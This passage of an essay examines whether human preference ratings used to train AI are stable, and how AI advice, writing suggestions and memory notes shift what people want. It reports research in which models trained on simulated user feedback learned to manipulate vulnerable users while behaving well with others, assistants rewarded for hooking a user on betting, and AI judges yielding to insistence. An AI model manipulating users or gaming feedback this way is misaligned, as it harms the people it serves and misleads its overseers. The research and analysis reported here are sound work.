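Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns not to mention a grant for poorer students because most of its users are well off. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of users and −1 to everyone else, who find it annoying, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method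 using only comparisons can always recover the average value.

Their narrower result for harmless noise is that the reward model ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response, independently of the others. This condition reasonably describes slips and whims, but not a mood that makes people favour soothing answers.

### Raters who miss a swap

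Wu also adapted the choice-blindness experiments to AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short responses and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that labelled it as their choice. People pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

Their explanations suggest that they remembered more than this. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response they had originally chosen, not the swapped one they were shown. In 42 it fitted the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. AI models sorted the explanations, with manual checks. So people clearly defended the wrong response in about a fifth of cases, and in a third they seem to have described what they had originally liked without checking the response in front of them.

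Wu argues that choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, undermines the data used for RLHF. But nobody swaps the responses in ordinary rating work, and the label records what people clicked before they explained anything. Missing a swap doesn't show that people would click differently the next time, and Wu leaves that retest to future work. Wu's participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but different people had made those labels and may have had different tastes.

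In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The other 32% includes changes to "about the same", so the share of judgements that switched to the other response may be smaller. With so few comparisons, the true rate of repeating a preference could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

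Developers can use AI judges instead of human raters, but some AI judges can be misled about their own choices. Wu tested fifteen, all released in 2025 or earlier, on 200 pairs of responses. After each judge had chosen a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%, even though their earlier answers were still in the conversation for them to check. When those answers gave a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly for four judges (from 1.5% to 51.7% for DeepSeek-R1), but six judges still almost never accepted the claim.

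Arguing worked much better. When Wu described the choice correctly but insisted that the other response was much better, the typical judge gave in 91% of the time. This is a serious weakness if a judge has to defend its verdicts, but it matters less if developers just collect its first answer.

### Whether a rating reflects a preference at all

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences before working out how to combine them. It distinguishes four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone with no view gives because the task requires one. A constructed preference depends on which considerations come to mind at the time. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread question. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, which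 may still be weak.

They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that the percentage alone isn't enough to tell why the person chose A. Someone who always picked the response on the left would also choose A 75% of the time if A appeared there in three out of four contexts.

This objection is stronger for constructed preferences than for non-attitudes. If people with no view answer at random, they split evenly between two responses. This dilutes the data, but the reward model still correctly learns to score the responses equally. Their answers mislead the model when they fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

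Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because they had picked these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't describe ratings as a whole.

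PRISM's design could also explain some of these cases. Participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt together, using a slider that didn't show the numbers. The same greeting could get a higher score next to worse greetings than next to better ones, so people's scores may have changed even though their order of preference stayed the same.

It is also unclear how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM differed by at least 15 points, but also that the average difference was 23.7. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, while the 44 identical ones differed by 35.

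A second dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful various requests are. People rated differently worded versions of the same request more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because consistent raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, as did the film fans who gave every film a 7 or an 8. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove people who use the whole scale, along with their more lenient views.

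### Instructions that lasted 22 months

People's general instructions for AI seem much steadier than their ratings. In 2023, PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI models to behave. About 22 months later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original 1,500 for *PRISM-X*, showed them what they had written and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. 92% agreed that it did, even though the share who used AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in that time.

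However, people may agree with their own earlier instructions because they want to look consistent or because, as the swap experiment suggests, they don't read them closely. They might also agree with almost any reasonable statement. If 85% would also endorse a stranger's instructions, the 92% would be weak evidence that individuals had kept their own preferences. A stricter study would ask people to write new instructions before showing them the old ones, and would show some of them a stranger's.

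When people had the chance to edit their earlier statements, 46.8% did. Only 8% hadn't agreed that their statement still held, so at least 39% agreed that it did and edited it anyway. The edits averaged 121 characters, about one sentence, in statements of two to five sentences, though Kirk and colleagues call them small. Many people apparently kept the gist and revised the details.

This is compatible with unstable ratings, even though both studies draw on the same pool of people. Someone can want AI to be honest and balanced throughout a two-year period and still rate the same answer inconsistently. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity at 87 one time and 54 another. Similarly, people's descriptions of their own risk taking were steadier than their choices between lotteries.

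### What a person's own ratings added

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether training on the 2023 ratings could produce a model that people liked better in 2025. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a profile of each person. Participants talked to both versions, an untrained version, and one given a written description of the participant. They did not know which was which.

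| Model | First response chosen as favourite | Rating compared with the untrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings plus personal profile | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Untrained version | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

*From Kirk and colleagues; ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.*

Adding the personal profile raised ratings by about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total gain. The trained models' first responses were also about 50 characters longer than the untrained model's, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length caused those choices, it would account for over half of the personalised model's initial advantage and about four fifths of the pooled model's. The personalised model still had a significant advantage after adjustment for length. Training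 also made the models more flattering and more like companions, and people gave higher ratings to both traits.

The written descriptions may have done badly because the models were small and the prompts were basic. But information about the user doesn't always improve more capable models' responses either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred responses that drew on their personal memories 39% of the time and responses written without them 42% of the time. When the instructions encouraged as much personal detail as possible, those figures were 35% and 49%. Under ordinary instructions, memories helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but clearly hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro.

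Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant to test whether simulated users could replace real ones. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, though a correlation across only four models isn't strong evidence. They identified a person's favourite only 32% of the time, or 40% when GPT-4o saw the person's real conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own scores and rankings from the same sitting agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The order in which the models were listed also heavily influenced the simulated users, which ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%. A developer who tested personalisation this way might choose the right model overall but learn very little about individuals.

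### Better ways to collect judgements

Repeating some comparisons is the most direct way to measure instability, and it takes fairly few repeats. If people change their answers about a quarter of the time, 500 repeats spread over many raters would measure that rate to within about four percentage points. Swapping the order of the responses helps rule out a habit of picking the one on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with ratings on a five-point scale, which changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. But those ratings seem to have been about how similar two responses were, and people may be more consistent when describing responses than when choosing between them.

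Repeated questions can't detect a stable bias, since raters who always favour flattery would get perfect scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing raters who fail, or giving their judgements less weight, leads to better reward models.

Asking people how strongly they prefer a response takes even less work. In the three-day retest, people stuck with 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". A gap in this direction is expected, but it could be due to chance, as it rests on only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences. The researchers then used only the strong preferences, 291 of 821 judgements. Their reward model predicted 73% of these, and an AI judge predicted 60%. The reward model was right almost as often as people repeated their own strong preferences, although the retest was harder because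 people could also answer "about the same". But discarding slight preferences also removes close calls, which are the most informative.

There is much less evidence that deliberation helps. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a tool that helps people work out their reasons before they judge how an assistant should behave. Five computer science students tried it, and nobody trained a model on the results. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that people reported different preferences when the interface changed or when they were trained to judge in a particular way, and that the effect of training carried over to a new task. The aim was to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. This can make the data easier to learn from, but raters who have learned a formula may answer more consistently without their answers reflecting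 what they want any more accurately.

A reward model can also give each response a range of scores instead of one, and this approach has the clearest evidence of a practical benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on data in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without including which instruction each rater had. The share of variation the models could explain fell from at least 0.77 on either set alone to 0.53 on the two combined, suggesting that the data lacked information that affected the raters' choices. On prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, and was only two percentage points less accurate about which responses people found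 helpful.

In that experiment, the hidden context was a known conflict between two sets of instructions, not people changing their minds. A wide range of scores could mean that raters disagree with each other, that each rater's answer depends on the situation, or that nobody has a view. The first calls for giving different users different answers, the second for finding out about the situation, and the third for not treating the raters' answers as preferences. Developers can't tell these cases apart without asking some of the same raters again, in more than one situation.

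## When an AI model's advice changes what people want

Asking people again is less useful if an AI model has changed their answers in the meantime. Suppose an assistant tells a user that she would really prefer a quiet hotel. She books one, likes it, and says the assistant was right. The assistant may have identified a preference she had overlooked. But she may have had no preference until she heard the prediction, in which case her agreement shows only that she was open to suggestion.

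### Predictions that move ratings

In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films they had already rated. Beside some of the films, the site showed a predicted rating that the researchers had deliberately made too high or too low. Users tended to move their ratings towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. But users who saw distorted predictions were less satisfied with the site, so they weren't completely fooled.

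Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported in 2013 that a recommender's distorted ratings shift people's own ratings, even of something they have just experienced, such as a television episode. The shift grew steadily with the size of the distortion. It also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so it wasn't just the anchoring that an irrelevant number can produce.

These effects make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film two stars without seeing a prediction. The site predicts four, and seeing this moves her rating halfway, to three. The site records an error of one star, when its real error was two. In general, if seeing a prediction moves ratings a fraction λ of the way toward it, a site that is wrong by e stars records an error of (1 − λ)e.

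The site's later accuracy depends on whether the display changed her taste or only her rating. Suppose the site uses each rating as its next prediction. If her taste is still two stars, her later ratings will be 2.5 and then 2.25, and the site's predictions will gradually approach two. But if her taste has changed to three stars, the site will predict three, she will give it three, and the recorded error will be zero from then on, so the site's record looks better if it changed her taste. To measure how well the site predicts her own taste, its designers would have to hide some predictions at random.

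Recommendations can also change tastes without displaying a prediction, by changing what people are used to. The economist Samsun Knight has built a mathematical model of this, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. In the model, people like a style more after moderate exposure and get bored of it after too much. One recommender treats high engagement as a sign of quality, without accounting for the familiarity its own recommendations created. When users ignore an unfamiliar style, it rates the style as bad, and it eventually stops trying new ones. Users then don't hear new styles often enough to acquire a taste for them, so the recommender's data seem to confirm its mistaken ratings.

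A recommender that accounted for familiarity but optimized only for the short term also recommended too few unfamiliar items. Simulated users were better off when the recommender made moderate errors, because the errors occasionally exposed them to something new. The model had no human participants, so it shows how such a loop could arise but not how common it is.

### A coin flip that experts followed

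In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* described a randomised trial with professional analysts and Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper on the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin explain that the 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They analysed whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative had worked, and recommended what to do with it.

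The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, which the analysts didn't know. The agent made the best honest case it could for its option. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, adds that the agent was told to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for each decision.

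| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

*Options from Turner; percentages from Obozrevatel.*

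On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent favouring a given option rather than the other therefore raised the share of analysts choosing it from 14% to 86%, or by 72 percentage points. Unless some analysts deliberately chose against the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions.

The coin contained no information about the analysts, yet it predicted their choices 86% of the time. An assistant that guessed what each analyst "really" preferred and then argued for it could have matched that accuracy without knowing anything about them.

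Suppose an assistant has this much influence on a user, and half the time it recommends what she would have chosen without it. When it does, she agrees. When it doesn't, she still agrees 72% of the time. If she agrees, the probability that the assistant picked the option she would have chosen anyway is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 58%.

Her agreement has raised the probability by only eight points. If she disagrees, by contrast, the assistant can be sure it was wrong.

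Some analysts had taken a side before the agent argued for one. According to Mediafax, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, which means they kept their choice in 94% of the cases where it agreed. They therefore ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time, the average of 60% and 94%. Since the overall figure was 86%, analysts who hadn't taken a side must have followed the agent even more often, as one would expect if many of them were forming their views as they went along.

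The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. In the main analysis, the difference was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, points out that an analysis without adjustments gave p = 0.037, and that both tests were one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to get.

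By that stage, analysts had their own estimate of the programme's effect, but the agent had already influenced how they calculated it. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An assistant could influence Ruth's decision in the same way by comparing the farm and the hospital on pay, without ever telling her which to choose.

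### Whose arguments they were

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who gave it more credit.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, unlike the participants in the choice-blindness experiments, who defended choices they hadn't made. But the analysts' accounts often left out the agent's part in their decisions. That doesn't prove that they were hiding it or hadn't noticed it, since people asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where those reasons came from.

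TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. This is a fair defence of each individual analyst, but it works less well for the group. If analysts had weighed the best case for each option, it shouldn't have mattered much which case the agent made. Most went along with whichever one they heard, though the trial can't show whether they were persuaded or just didn't want to argue. If many research teams used a model with the same leaning, they might reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

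The trial is limited evidence about what people want because it tested analytical judgements, not tastes or choices about how to live. An analyst can use the data to check an argument about how to weight farms, while someone wondering whether she likes opera has to consult her own feelings, which could make her either harder or easier to influence. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents strong leanings, and Obozrevatel notes that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. Every agent had a leaning, so the trial can't show what analysts would have chosen with a neutral one.

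Working without the agent wasn't obviously better. Mediafax reports that six of the 11 other analysts who chose to do so made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes, versus 65 for those who used the agent. But they were less experienced, so the agent may not explain these differences.

Advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. When people saw a suggestion, they were much less likely to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. These were questions of fact, but a user with no preference between two hotels might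 become confident in a similar way, and there would be no correct answer to check that confidence against.

### Opinions that shift while people write

An AI model can have this kind of influence without giving advice. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues at Cornell had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested sentences saying it is, and others had one that suggested sentences saying it isn't. People were more likely to argue for the position their assistant suggested, and their own views in a later survey leaned the same way.

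Sterling Williams-Ceci, also at Cornell, and colleagues extended this to other issues, such as the death penalty, in two preregistered experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Suggestions that appeared during writing had more effect than similar text that people only read. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

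Perhaps people came to believe the suggestions because they had accepted them as their own words, much as choosing something can make people like it a little more. But the surveys came soon after the writing, so it is unclear how long the new opinions lasted. The experiments also studied political and social attitudes, which people may form differently from personal tastes.

### What an assistant writes down

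An assistant with a memory can keep acting on a passing wish long after the user has forgotten it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users who donated their chat histories. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request from the user to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways.

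Dash and colleagues also conclude that 84% of the notes were grounded in what users had said. That figure measures how many of a note's words also appear in the conversation or in earlier notes about the same user. Without earlier notes, it is 63%, so the higher figure partly reflects ChatGPT repeating its own notes. A note can also share words with the conversation without being true. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been looking for a present for a friend. When the researchers had GPT-4o judge the notes' meaning, it classed 77% as stating or paraphrasing what was said, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

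About half of the notes described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% (about 38% of all the notes) recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Dash and colleagues class desires as durable, unlike emotions, and take their frequency as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting information. Some desires last, but many of the preferences in the retest studies changed within days or weeks.

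A note usually also leaves out the circumstances. If Ruth says after a night shift that she wants the farm, an assistant might save "Ruth wants to take over her uncle's farm". It might then suggest courses on sheep farming and ask how her plans are going. If she becomes keener on the farm, the note will appear to have been right, even if she would have forgotten the idea after a good night's sleep.

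### Approval before and after acting

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how far each conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a conversation might distort someone's value judgements if they relied on the AI to tell them whether their partner was a bad person, or their actions if they let the AI write every message to that partner.

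Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% had at least a moderate risk of one of the three. These rates depend on the accuracy of the AI's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% were within one level of a human's rating on the four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating in all but the severe cases.

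Users asked Claude what to do, or for a message to send, and usually accepted what they got. Mostly, they weren't resisting pressure from it. Sharma and colleagues consider this deference harmful when someone ends up with false beliefs, or judges and acts against their own values. They don't consider it harmful in itself, any more than relying on satellite navigation is. The distinction is sensible, but a single conversation seldom shows what a user's values are.

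The researchers also examined a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion got more thumbs-up than average. According to Anthropic, conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

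Some of this reversal is built into the method, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people like such advice until they have to live with the results. The researchers identified actions against a user's values partly by signs of regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". People who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the signs included acting on the belief, which doesn't require regret. The method would also miss anyone who regretted the advice but never came back to say so. A better test would be to contact users some weeks after they received advice, whether or not they had complained.

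The higher ratings given at the time don't have this problem, and they matter for training because a developer who rewarded a model for thumbs-up ratings could end up encouraging these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on invented prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to the responses with more potential for distortion.

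### Whose preferences should count

Micah Carroll and colleagues set out the theoretical problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person has preferences θₜ at time t rather than one fixed θ, and the AI's actions can affect the person's later preferences. R(θ, x) is how much someone with preferences θ values an outcome x, so the AI's designers have to decide which θ to use. They could add up R(θₜ, xₜ), which judges each moment by the person's preferences at the time. They could also judge every moment by the person's first preferences, θ₀, or by their last.

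Suppose an assistant can influence how Nadia spends her next ten evenings. She now watches crime dramas, which she values at 5 an evening. The assistant could encourage her to join a choir, which she would value at 3 for the first two evenings and at 8 once she had acquired a taste for it. Or it could introduce her to a betting app, which she would value at 1 for the first two evenings and at 9 once she was hooked.

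| Whose preferences count | Dramas | Choir | Betting | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's present ones | 50 | 30 | 10 | Dramas |
| Those she has each evening | 50 | 70 | 74 | Betting |
| Her final ones | 50 | 80 | 90 | Betting |

*Total value of ten evenings in an invented case.*

Using Nadia's present preferences protects her from the betting app but also stops the assistant from suggesting the choir. The other two rules allow the choir but reward the assistant even more for getting her hooked on betting. Requiring both her present and her final preferences to favour a change would again leave her with the dramas.

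A compromise that counts her present and final preferences equally can work with these numbers. The choir scores 55, while the dramas and the betting app each score 50. But an assistant could defeat this compromise by creating a stronger craving. If the app hooked her so strongly that she valued it at 12 an evening, it would score 65 and win. Changing the weights would not then make the choir win, because it beats the app only if her present preferences get more than two thirds of the weight, and it beats the dramas only if they get less than 60%.

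Another option is to make the assistant short-sighted, so that it gains nothing tonight from changing what Nadia will want next week. Carroll and colleagues find that this can partly help. A short-sighted assistant can still change her by accident, and, as with Knight's short-sighted recommender, nothing rewards it for helping her acquire a new taste. They compare eight ways of defining the AI's goal and find that each one either risks influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious, though they don't prove that no better definition exists.

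In another 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Checking average behaviour could easily miss this. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or may complain sooner.

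### Telling help from manipulation

To recommend the choir but not the betting app, an assistant needs to consider how each would change Nadia, as well as how much she would enjoy the result. It also has to be honest, which rules out telling her that most people win. But the agents in Anthropic's trial argued honestly and still got most analysts to accept whichever option was chosen by coin flip, so an assistant also has to mention the best reasons against its recommendation.

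Nadia's later approval is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate, because the influence may have produced that approval. Once hooked, she might sincerely say she is glad she found the app. Her approval would be more convincing if it lasted after she learned how her preference had formed, including what the assistant or the betting company gained from it. Even then, people can't always correct for an influence they know about, as the warnings in the co-writing experiments suggest.

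Asking for her consent beforehand avoids this problem. The assistant could tell her that many people dislike the first few rehearsals but come to love singing, and ask whether she wants to try it for a month. As with Paul's transformative experiences, she can't know what it will be like, but she can still decide whether to take the chance. If the assistant described the betting app just as truthfully, she would probably refuse. Asking first allows a helpful change that the assistant would have to rule out if it followed her present preferences each evening.

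Consent has weaknesses too. In the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, many users had asked for exactly the guidance they got, some of them during a crisis. The way an assistant describes the options can also influence whether people consent. So the standard should probably be stricter when the user is vulnerable, when the change would be hard to reverse, or when the company behind the assistant would profit from it.

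Developers could at least measure how much an assistant influences users. With users who had agreed to take part, they could randomly vary which of two suitable options it favours, as Anthropic did. If users mostly end up with the favoured option, the developers shouldn't count users' agreement as evidence that the assistant knew what they wanted. This result wouldn't prove manipulation, since both options may be fine and the users may have had no view.

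An assistant could also record when Ruth said each thing about the farm, whether she had just come off a night shift, and whether it had already given her its opinion. If she later agreed with its advice, it could compare her new answer with answers it hadn't influenced. After several years of daily conversations, though, there might be few of those left.
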